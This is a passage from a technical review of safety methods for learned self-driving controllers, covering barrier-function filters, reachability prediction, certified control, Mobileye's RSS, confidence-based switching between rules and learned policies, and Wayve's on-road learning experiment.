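where λ is between 0 and 1. This is a CBF condition, with B in place of h. If B is not negative now, full braking always satisfies the condition, because it follows the path already checked. An acceptable action therefore always exists. The filter doesn't have to choose full braking, though, and looks for the acceptable action closest to the policy's proposal.

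Each car also has to choose its action without knowing what the others are choosing. Xu and colleagues divide the spare distance between two cars' predicted braking paths between the cars, giving more to the one that is approaching the other. If each car stays within its share, their combined movements cannot use up the required clearance. The quadratic program is an approximation, so the filter checks its answer against the exact conditions and brakes fully if it cannot find an answer that meets them.

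To make the test hard, the researchers used ten policies from early in training that still drove fast and crashed often. They ran each policy for three simulated minutes on each of the two maps, giving 60 one-minute runs per filter. In the table, a run "lost the guarantee" if at any point even full braking would not have kept a required clearance.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to backup per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Arrivals per second |
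|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step CBF, lane coordinates | 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step CBF, cars as discs | 0.47 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One-step CBF, smoothed rectangles | 0.38 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step CBF, exact convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup CBF, fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
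| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The one-step filters use conditions like the car-following condition above, and they failed in the same way. Each of their collisions came after a step at which the optimisation problem had no solution. They had to relax their constraints in 18–59% of steps.

Xu and colleagues also changed one part of their filter at a time and found that the longer prediction prevented the crashes, while the exact vehicle shapes mattered much less. The cars still collided 0.61 times per kilometre when the filter used the one-step condition with exact shapes, but they never collided when it used the longer prediction with simplified shapes.

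Model predictive shielding was as safe as the new filter but switched to full braking 20 times as often. The fixed-horizon backup CBF had no collisions either, but it divides responsibility between cars by a rule that is exact only in continuous time, and it lost the guarantee in almost a quarter of the runs. The new filter took about 13 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. A central version that solved the problem for all the cars together was no safer and became too slow for real time at about 20 cars.

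In another test, the researchers replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with filtered RL cars that had trained further with the filter. Over 115 km the cars had no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Most of the gain came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers entered ahead of a circulating car half the time when it was 3.9 seconds away, compared with 1.4 seconds for the RL cars. In one case the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The filter allows such entries because it has no constraint for right of way. Typical jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high as with human drivers.

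The simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filter uses to predict their motion, so these experiments don't test the model. The absence of collisions confirms the proof and the code but doesn't show whether the filter would work with worn brakes or on a wet road. The guarantee also assumes that every vehicle cooperates and that messages arrive reliably and without delay. The recordings contained only cars and vans, with no pedestrians or cyclists. Xu and colleagues plan laboratory experiments and tests in mixed traffic.

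### Using the barrier function as a reward

A filter doesn't change the policy, so a bad policy keeps proposing bad actions. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) instead used a CBF to train the policy. At each step, they checked the cars' proposed actions against the one-step condition and penalized any violation. The cars executed the proposed actions without a filter.

They tested this at a simulated four-way intersection with model-sized cars travelling at up to 1 m/s. One baseline penalised short distances to other cars, and the other penalised a short *time to collision*, the time until two cars would meet if neither changed its velocity. Each car that reached its exit earned one point and each collision lost one, with a small deduction for rough driving.

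Averaged over all the settings tried, the CBF reward scored 7.2, time to collision −2.3 and distance −2.8. These averages depend heavily on which settings the researchers include. With the best setting for each reward, the scores were much closer, at 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5. Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a filter would have had to correct the best policies: 1.3% for the CBF reward, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. They give no separate collision rate, so a score of 8.5 could mean a few arrivals with hardly any collisions or many arrivals with many collisions.

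The roundabout study does report collision rates, and they are less favourable to a one-step CBF reward. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three rewards and tested them without a filter on the training map and the other map.

| Safety reward | Collisions per km, training map | Collisions per km, other map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step CBF | 0.71 | 1.61 |
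| CBF with braking prediction | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The one-step reward was only slightly better than time to collision on the training map and worse on the unseen map. The reward based on the braking prediction was far better on both, but its policies still crashed about once every 1.7 km on the unseen map, so they still needed the filter.

The researchers then trained the early policies further with the new filter active, penalising each correction. No car collided during this training. When they removed the filter afterwards, the policies collided 0.04 times per kilometre, 95% less than before. Further training without a filter, using time to collision, reduced the rate only to 0.59, and the cars collided 2.29 times per kilometre during that training.

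### What filtering costs in the long run

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a filter does not prevent the policy from learning the best way to drive.

One approach treats the filter as part of the environment. If the policy steers towards a wall, the effect is that of the safe action the filter substitutes. Suppose the filter is *perfect*, meaning it changes an action when, and only when, that action would lead to a state from which failure may be unavoidable. The policy can then take every safe action unchanged, and any unsafe action it proposes is replaced by a safe one. The behaviours possible with the filter are therefore exactly the safe behaviours, so the best filtered policy is as good as the best safe policy. An RL algorithm that normally converges to the best policy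 will still do so with the filter in place.

The theorem also requires that each training run starts in a safe state, that the environment and rewards follow the same rules throughout, and that the same filter stays in place after training. It does not cover how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned backup controller, and accepted the action if the robot could still stop safely. It had no violations during training in five repetitions of each task, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. Another filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

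These conditions are hard to meet in traffic. A perfect filter needs the complete set of states from which the car can stay safe, and Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing this set does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Practical filters are stricter and can rule out good driving, as two filters did in Kim and colleagues' highway study. In the roundabout study, the strictest setting (λ = 0.1) reduced arrivals from 1.20 to 1.02 per second. Traffic also does not follow fixed rules if other drivers change their behaviour in response to the car.

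### Every legal move of every other driver

The roundabout filter predicts where the other cars will go from the routes they transmit. Human drivers don't transmit their routes, so a filter for ordinary traffic has to allow for whatever they might do. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has worked on this problem for more than a decade.

In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici point out that estimating the probability of each movement by other road users cannot formally guarantee that a manoeuvre is free of collisions. They instead compute reachable sets, which contain all the positions those road users could reach. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² will cover between 11 and 19 metres in one second, and between 14 and 46 metres in two. With sideways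 movement added, each range becomes an area of road. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014), Althoff and Dolan require that the automated car's own area never overlap that of any other road user. They demonstrated this check in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

The areas that other cars could reach grow so quickly that they would soon fill the road and leave the automated car nowhere to go. Traffic rules make these areas smaller. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a road with a no-passing sign. A program computes everywhere the other car could physically go, then removes what the sign forbids. It has to remove whole manoeuvres, not just places, because the other car could reach some legal positions only by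 overtaking illegally.

When the group's prediction tool, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, detects that a road user has broken a traffic rule, it drops the relevant assumptions about that user, which makes the user's predicted area larger. It can do this only after the violation, when the automated car may already have no safe maneuver left.

A safety filter must also account for vehicles that the sensors cannot see. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, predict all acceptable behaviours of both visible road users and those that might be hidden. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes a planner that assumes an unseen vehicle could be anywhere in the hidden area, within a range of speeds. At three simulated intersections, the planner avoided every collision while keeping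 the car moving at a reasonable speed.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) uses these predictions in a filter that works with any motion planner. The filter checks the planner's intended trajectory against the predicted areas and supplies a fallback for critical situations. TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* reports that in simulations based on everyday traffic, the filter prevented accidents without making the driving worse, and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies.

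The proof establishes *legal safety*, which means the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules. This is weaker than never being in an accident, because the proof still holds if a speeding driver runs a red light and hits the car.

Researchers continue to look for smaller areas. *FloCOS* (2026) trains a network to predict them, but the car is then certain to avoid a collision only if the predicted area contains the other vehicle. Part of the safety argument would again depend on a network that learned from examples.

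### When the filter receives the wrong gap

In the car-following example, suppose the gap is 40 metres but the sensor reports 45. The filter calculates h = 10 and lets the car hold its speed, when it should be braking at 1.67 m/s². If the reading stays 5 metres too high, the car ends up following at 22.5 metres instead of 27.5, which is probably harmless. But if the perception network fails to detect the car ahead, the filter has no gap from which to calculate h and allows every action.

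Chow and colleagues, from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and the Federal University of Minas Gerais, argue that the main weakness of conventional filters for autonomous cars is that they rely on correctly interpreted sensor data, and interpreting that data is more complicated and error-prone than control. A proof about such a filter, like one about a decision tree, therefore holds only if the sensor data is interpreted correctly.

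Giving the filter its own simple perception system does not solve the problem. Chow and colleagues want a filter that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. They show how these goals conflict using the example of snow, which produces LiDAR reflections close to the car. A simple filter could brake when 10% of the LiDAR points are close, but it could then miss a motorcycle, which may cover less than that. A lower threshold would make the car brake for snowflakes. Telling snow from a motorcycle takes a more complex algorithm, which is harder to verify.

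Their alternative, *certified control*, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For each action, the main controller must submit a *certificate* containing the proposed action, sensor data that support it, and sometimes an interpretation of those data, such as the position of the lane lines. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent any. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

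### Lidar evidence for a clear road

A LiDAR point is good evidence of free space because the beam must have travelled unobstructed to the place where it was reflected. To continue straight ahead, the controller has to submit points beyond the stopping distance that cover the width and height of the lane without large gaps. It can leave out points that it classifies as snow. If it leaves out points from a real obstacle, the coverage has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate.

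With the setting Chow and colleagues describe, a certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph (113 km/h). At 96 metres, it would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. A finer setting would need more points and take longer to check.

In a test on a one-tenth-scale car, the controller filtered out confetti dropped in front of the car as artificial snow, and the monitor accepted the remaining points. When the controller was made to wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor blocked the car. The monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's snow filtering.

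In the reflective corridor, this rule would also have prevented the racing car's controller from submitting a lost ray as evidence of free space, because a lost ray has no point of reflection. The monitor would probably have stopped the car before it hit the wall.

The monitor uses only shape and size, so it cannot tell a paper bag from a rock. Thin horizontal objects such as parking barriers can fall between the sensor's 16 scan rows. A certificate shows only that the road is clear now. A filter would still need predictions like those of Althoff's group to account for a pedestrian about to step into the road.

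### Checking lane lines in camera images

Lane lines are harder to certify because they are a convention and not a physical obstacle. The controller sends the monitor the camera image and two curves representing the lane lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, and then that they match bright lines or edges in the image.

Chow and colleagues ran this check on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lane lines or a line had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, too slow for use on the road. They report no rates of missed errors or false alarms, so the test doesn't establish how reliably the check finds errors.

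They also used an image from a Tesla that had nearly driven into a concrete barrier, apparently because its software mistook a band of reflected sunlight for a lane line. The parallelism and spacing test rejected those lines. Since another reflection might pass that test, they added one that requires LiDAR points on the lines to lie on the ground. To try it with the model car, they put one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform so that the two looked like a lane to the camera, and the monitor rejected them. But the monitor relies on the main controller's unproven estimate of where the ground is.

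Certified control still depends on the sensors, brakes and steering working correctly. It also requires the controller to submit evidence for its actions, such as lane lines. A network that converts camera pixels directly into a steering angle doesn't output lane lines, so the developer would have to add a separate perception system that does.

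## Hybrid designs that divide driving between learned and hand-written parts

Hybrid designs limit what the learned part does, whereas a safety filter corrects a learned controller that could otherwise do all the driving. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed letting a network choose goals while a conventional planner works out the trajectory. In a design from a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a conventional controller drives by default and hands over to a learned policy only in situations where that policy has a good enough record.

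### Goals from a network, trajectories from a planner

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) explains Mobileye's design using a double merge, in which traffic enters a 100-metre stretch of road from both sides and some of the cars on each side have to cross to the other.

The learned part outputs a target speed, a sideways position (a lane centre or the line between two lanes) and a label for every other vehicle. The label determines whether the planner makes the car give way to that vehicle, go first, or keep its distance.

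The planner turns these goals into costs. It considers trajectories made of ten positions, 0.1 seconds apart, and adds cost for straying from the target speed or position. If the label is "give way", the car should reach the point where the two paths meet at least half a second after the other vehicle, so the cost is

max(0, other vehicle's arrival time − own arrival time + 0.5)

If the other vehicle arrives after 0.4 seconds and the car after 0.6, the cost is 0.3. If the car instead arrives after 0.9 seconds or more, the cost is zero.

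The planner then picks the best-scoring trajectory that satisfies its hard constraints. The car must stay on the roadway and must not come close to any place where another vehicle is expected to be at about the same time. If the network decides to go ahead of a lorry that isn't slowing down, the planner favours trajectories that go first but discards any that pass too close to the lorry's predicted path.

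With ten other vehicles, each target speed has 413,343 possible combinations of labels and sideways positions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the decision into a series of small ones. The car first decides whether to change lanes. If so, it can move over immediately, push its way in by driving on the lane line, or stay in its lane for now. It then chooses whether to speed up or slow down, and labels the other vehicles one at a time. A separate small network makes each kind of decision. This also makes training easier, because two or three seconds of driving are enough to judge a label, while a whole merge takes about 25 seconds.

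They count interpretability as a benefit of this structure. An engineer can see that the car chose to push in and to give way to the third vehicle, which is much more informative than a steering angle. The reasons for each choice are still hidden in a network's weights.

The networks learned first from human driving and then through RL in a simulator. In the simulator, half the cars learned while the other half kept a fixed policy, and the halves swapped roles over ten rounds. Mobileye published videos of the result but no collision rates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, so the main support for the design is their argument about rewards.

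### Why a bigger crash penalty does not solve the problem

Suppose every drive without an accident earns between −1 and 1, and every drive with one earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by p × r. With a penalty of 1,000 and one accident in a million drives, the reduction is 0.001 points. A reckless policy therefore scores higher if it gains more than this by overtaking more often. For rare accidents to affect the average reward as much as a completed manoeuvre, r has to be at least about 1/p. If the target is one accident in a billion drives, the penalty has to be about a billion.

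Such a penalty makes the score extremely noisy. The paper's lemma gives a lower limit for the variance of the total reward:

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

This follows because variance is the average of the squared reward minus the square of the average reward. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average of the squares, and the average reward can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p).

For p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10⁹, the first term is a billion and the second is just under 4, so the standard deviation is about 31,600, while ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. This is a minimum, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the penalty r to be much larger than 1/p, and the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to r.

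The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of drives, so estimating this average to within a point takes about a billion drives. At 25 seconds per merge, that is nearly 800 years of driving. A smaller penalty doesn't reduce the number of drives needed. If reckless driving gains only 0.01 points per drive, a penalty of 10 million is enough to cancel the gain, and the standard deviation drops to about 316. But training must then detect a difference a hundred times smaller, which still takes about a billion drives.

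Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that learns from average reward needs at least 1/p drives, where p is the probability of an accident on a drive. This bound is too strong because it assumes that accidents are as rare in training as on the road. A simulator can start thousands of drives just before a likely collision and correct for how seldom such situations occur. Developers can also penalise near misses, or train a separate network to predict risk, as Wen and colleagues did for lane keeping. But these methods work only for dangers that the developers thought of simulating, and the correction requires knowing how common each danger is.

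The argument is a good reason to move a known requirement, such as a minimum gap, from the reward to the planner. It doesn't show that the planner's constraints cover every kind of accident.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In the 2016 paper, the planner's constraints cover only the next second. A car travelling at 16 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.7 seconds to stop, so a trajectory could satisfy the constraints and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash. This is the same lack of recursive feasibility that affects simple safety filters.

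A year later, Mobileye proposed a set of rules that deal with this problem, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from five common-sense rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
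- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

They then turn the rules into formulas. For a car following another, the minimum safe gap is

v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's speed. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes at B while the rear car accelerates at a for its whole response time t before braking at b.

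Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 65 metres before it stops and the front car covers 25, so the safe gap is about 40 metres.

If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must react within the response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that always does this never hits the one in front, because the gap becomes unsafe before any collision, when there is still just enough room to stop. With several vehicles around, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest.

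In Mobileye's hybrid design, rules like these can serve as the planner's hard constraints. The network may select the option to go first, but the planner accepts only trajectories that keep the required gaps. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed part of the theory by using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to prove that there are no lengthwise collisions. The proof also applies to code generated from the model.

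Like the Munich group's filter, RSS aims only for legal safety. Its guarantee also depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres sooner, and the rear car may hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would rule this out, but it would increase the safe gap to 65 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note would not allow normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values.

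These constraints limit how well the car can drive. On a busy road, other drivers will move into a 40-metre gap, and each time the car has to drop back. The network can't learn to accept a shorter gap, even if drivers on that road made room in every one of a million merges. It also can't choose a goal that isn't on its list, such as reversing to let a lorry turn.

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, object more generally to separating decisions from motion planning. The part that picks the manoeuvre has no information about what the planner can carry out, so it may pick one that is inferior or impossible. Mobileye's training should reduce this problem, since the network's reward depends on the trajectories the planner produces.

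### Letting the rules drive until the network has a record

The Tsinghua group divides driving by situation. In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to benefit from a policy that is not yet well trained. A rule-based controller drives by default, and the learned policy takes over only when the controller seems to have difficulty with the situation and confidence in the policy is high.

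They calculate this confidence from the training record using the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the standard form of the central limit theorem. According to the theorem, the average of n independent results varies around the true average roughly in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single result. This gives a lower bound for the policy's true value. At 95% confidence, it is

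average result − 1.645 × σ/√n

In an invented example, the rule-based controller succeeds 70% of the time in some situation, and the learned policy has succeeded in 80% of its recorded attempts. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, σ is 0.4. After 16 attempts the lower bound is 0.64, so the rule-based controller keeps driving. After 100 attempts with the same success rate, the bound is 0.73 and the learned policy takes over. If later failures bring the bound back below 0.7, the rule-based controller takes over again.

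If the bounds are correct, the car should do at least as well as the rule-based controller, however bad the network is. In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either the rules or the learned policy alone.

In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) developed this into DCARL, which learns from data collected while driving and needs no long training phase beforehand. They make the stronger claim that more training always improves or maintains its current performance. They tested DCARL in simulation and on an experimental vehicle and report that it matched or beat the default controller at every stage.

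According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientists develop new method to guarantee self-driving safety*, vehicles at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics used the technology, and the team planned larger tests on open roads. Because Xinhua gives no distances or numbers of interventions, use at the Games is weak evidence of safety, especially since a car that relied entirely on its rules would also have completed its trips.

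### A left turn with ten value networks

In *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023) give detailed figures for UBRL, a related design from the same group. They used the CARLA simulator to test a left turn across traffic at a T-junction without traffic lights. Ten times a second, the controller chooses one of seven candidate trajectories or brakes. The rule-based planner predicts where the other vehicles will go, rejects the candidates that would hit them, and picks the best-scoring of the rest.

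UBRL replaces the single formula with ten value networks. Each starts from different random weights and receives a random 80% or so of the training examples, so the networks should disagree where data is scarce. The learned action replaces the planner's only if it passes three tests:

- Its average estimated value is at least as high as that of the planner's action.
- More than a set share of the ten networks rate it higher.
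- Training has covered both actions in similar situations at least a set number of times.

The networks estimate what happens if the car takes an action now and leaves everything afterwards to the rule-based planner. UBRL uses these estimates to check whether a single departure from the rules would help. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in RL, shows that a controller that departs from the rules only when doing so would help performs at least as well as the rules overall. The claimed minimum performance is based on this theorem, and the guarantee holds only if the value estimates are correct.

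The estimates also make the learned policy depend on the planner, because they assume the planner takes over. Inching forward to make room for a later turn may appear to have no benefit if the planner would never complete the turn.

Zhou and colleagues tested models saved at different stages of training, giving each 1,000 attempts. Ordinary RL did worse than the planner until about 120,000 training steps. UBRL did better than the planner at every stage, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. The planner therefore failed in about a third of its attempts or more, so falling back on it was still risky.

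A collision and standing still for five seconds both count as failures in the success rate, and both earn a reward of 0, compared with 1 for completing the turn. A car that completes 95 of 100 turns and crashes in the other five would score far better than one that completes 67 and waits in the other 33. UBRL could therefore crash more often than the rules while still meeting its guarantee of performing at least as well as they do.

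Mobileye's planner checks every trajectory, whichever goals the network chooses. But in UBRL, the learned policy can pick a trajectory that the planner rejected because it would cause a collision. Zhou and colleagues allow this because a fixed set of safe actions may exclude the best one. An assessor therefore can't approve a car that uses UBRL by examining only the hand-written part.

### When the confidence is misplaced

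Mobileye's argument about rare accidents also applies to confidence estimates. If a learned policy crashes once in 1,000 attempts at a manoeuvre, a record of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no crash. When it contains none, the calculated σ doesn't reflect the danger, and the lower bound is too high. The record can show that a policy merges faster long before it shows anything about rare crashes.

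Disagreement between networks is also a weak sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues measured the variance between ten networks' estimates in three situations. It was 0.005 for a situation covered 431 times in training, 0.013 for one covered 38 times, and 0.017 for one that never occurred in training, which is only slightly higher than the variance for the situation covered 38 times.

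This is why UBRL also counts training examples. It divides the range of each input into ten steps and treats situations in the same cell as similar. Three vehicles with four inputs each already produce a trillion cells. Most will stay empty, so the rules will keep driving in those situations. Larger cells would group together situations that call for different actions.

Counting examples cannot reveal differences that the inputs omit. UBRL receives the positions, speeds and headings of vehicles, so it cannot distinguish an icy junction from a dry one. The learned policy could take over at an icy junction because of 431 dry examples and pull out into a gap that is too short for an icy road.

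UBRL's performance also depends on its thresholds. Without the example count, UBRL missed some unreliable decisions, but requiring more than about 80 examples lowered its success rate. Requiring more than 40% of the networks to agree also reduced performance, because the planner drove more often. Zhou and colleagues measured these effects at one junction, and another might need different thresholds.

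### Changing drivers halfway across a junction

In one example run, the learned policy began the turn. After 0.2 seconds, the variance between the networks had risen to 0.028, in a situation that training had never covered. The planner took over and braked almost to a standstill, avoiding a possible collision with another turning car. At 0.6 seconds, the learned policy regained control and completed the turn.

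The switch helped here, but switching controllers halfway through a manoeuvre can also create danger. One controller may plan to clear the junction before the next car arrives, while the other would have waited at the line. Either plan is safe if followed throughout, but switching from the first to the second can leave the vehicle stopped in the path of traffic.

UBRL partly guards against this, because it rates each learned action on the assumption that the planner takes over next. That would be enough if its value estimates were exact. But half-finished turns are likely to be rare in the training data, so the estimates are probably least accurate during those turns, when accuracy matters most.

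Switching can also make the car hesitate. If the two controllers' actions have nearly equal values, small changes in sensor readings can make the car alternate between going and braking. Zhou and colleagues make each new trajectory start from the position, speed and acceleration of the last, which prevents sudden jolts but doesn't determine whether the car should go. Engineers commonly address this kind of problem by requiring a clear advantage before switching, or a minimum time between switches, but either could delay a handover that the car needs immediately.

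### Testing each update

Hu and colleagues point out that a driving policy with a rule-based fallback can still get worse after retraining. For example, its success rate could drop from 95% to 80% and still be well above the fallback's 67%. Their planner, HCPI-RL, keeps the fallback but also tests each new policy against the current one. It accepts the new policy only if a lower bound on that policy's performance is at least as high as the current policy's estimated performance.

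The test reuses drives recorded with the current policy, so the new version doesn't have to drive first. Each drive is weighted by how much more or less likely the new version is than the current policy to take the recorded actions, so a drive counts double if the new version is twice as likely to take them. The program then resamples the weighted results many times to estimate how much their average could vary, and derives the lower bound from that.

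In simulation, HCPI-RL collected 44.7% more reward than PPO (a standard RL algorithm) when other cars cut in suddenly, 108.2% more in emergency braking and 64.4% more in everyday cruising. Its driving efficiency was 19.2% higher than PPO's and 30.7% higher than a rule-based planner's. The reward percentages depend on how the designers scaled the reward, so they don't measure how much safer the car is.

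The method becomes less reliable on long drives, because the weight of a drive is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If the new version is 5% more likely to take each recorded action, a drive of 250 steps gets a weight of almost 200,000, and a few such drives can dominate the estimate. Repeated testing also raises the risk of accepting a version that is no better than the current one. At 95% confidence, the test may accept one in 20 such versions, so after 20 independent tests of them, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance could be as high as 64%.

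Other researchers have tried to reduce the drawbacks of caution. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (2023) argues that constant caution makes the car less mobile, and proposes a planner that adjusts its caution to the estimated confidence. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that safety constraints can keep a policy from exploring enough to learn well. *DRARL* (2025) deals with disengagements, when an automated car's self-driving system gives up control. It first looks for the reason for a disengagement, so that a chance event doesn't trigger an unnecessary update or make the policy too cautious.

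In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026), an expert intervenes where the policy might fail, and the policy learns from the interventions. In a test with static obstacles, the policy succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 13 and 12 for two standard RL algorithms. A conventional planner also succeeded in all 20, but its path was 8.6 metres long, compared with 7.7 for the policy. In some trials, the policy took a shorter way round an obstacle than the cautious expert had shown it, so a learned controller is not necessarily limited by its fallback. But the vehicle moved at only about 0.4 m/s, and 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

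## Learning on the road: Wayve's 2018 experiment and its risks

Most of the controllers described so far learned in a simulator or from recordings. In 2018 Wayve, then a small start-up in Cambridge, put an untrained network into a car and had it learn on a real road. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, call this the first demonstration of a deep RL agent driving a real car. Because the system had so few parts, it is easy to see what can go wrong when a controller learns in use.

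### Eleven episodes on a private road

The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, and its task was to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network received images from a single camera on the roof, plus the car's speed and steering angle. It output a steering position between −1 and 1 and a target speed for a conventional controller to match. All the training ran on a computer in the car.

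The algorithm was DDPG, which Ivanov and colleagues later used for some of their racing-car networks. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Speed added up over time gives distance, so the aim was to get as far as possible without a takeover. The critic learned from the target

value = speed + 0.9 × value of the next state

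where the second term is zero if the episode has ended. If the speed is a steady 2 and no takeover is coming, the value is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. On the last step before a takeover it is 2. The actor learned to avoid steering that led to such drops. The factor of 0.9 makes the policy short-sighted: at ten decisions a second, a reward two seconds away counts for only 12% of its value.

Kendall and colleagues trained one version directly on camera pixels. For the other, they added a network that learned from five episodes of random driving to compress each image into a short list of numbers.

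| Controller | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Takeovers in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead, constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

During training, the better version drove less than the length of the test road in total, averaging 18 metres per episode. The 15 minutes also included time between episodes, when the computer spent about 25 seconds on 250 updates while the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane.

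These are the best results for each version, on the same road the car had trained on, so they are weak evidence about other roads or rare failures. The 15 minutes also don't include the work of choosing the learning rate and other settings, which the team did in a simulator. The simulator was a poor guide to one of these choices, because compressing the images hardly helped there but cut the number of episodes from 35 to 11 on the real road.

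### One person as the safety system

Kendall and colleagues describe no program that checked whether the network was steering toward an obstacle or a lane edge. If the car headed for a ditch, the driver had to notice and touch the steering wheel or a pedal, or press the emergency stop. This intervention also served as the algorithm's failure signal. The driver decided which episodes counted, and could use an "undo" command to delete an episode and restore the earlier network, for example when somebody else wanted to use the road.

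The low speed made this workable, because a car at 10 km/h covers 2.8 metres during a one-second reaction time, compared with almost 14 at 50 km/h. The method becomes less efficient as the car improves. Kendall and colleagues point out that takeovers become rarer and the training signal weaker, so the driver has to supervise more driving for each takeover the car can learn from.

### Why let a car keep learning?

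Advocates of online learning argue that conditions change after release and a frozen policy cannot learn from them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-abstracting continual reinforcement learning for safe, efficient, and comfortable autonomous driving*, point to traffic and road surfaces that vary over time, and to passengers who want different things from a ride. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* adds extreme weather, unusual road layouts and unexpected human behaviour, and criticises treating a trained policy as finished until the next offline retraining. Tyres also wear out, and drivers in one city may leave shorter gaps than those in another. A frozen policy that brakes slightly late on worn tyres will keep doing so until the company sends out a new version, while one that learns could correct itself after a few hard stops.

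The strength of this argument depends on how fast conditions change and whether the policy can detect the change. A policy with frozen parameters can still adjust its actions to what it detects. If it receives an estimate of the road's grip and has trained on slippery roads, it can brake earlier on ice without further learning. Changes it can't detect do require new parameters, but many of them are slow. For example, Chen, Zhao and colleagues note that a road's profile changes too little within days for passengers to feel much difference.

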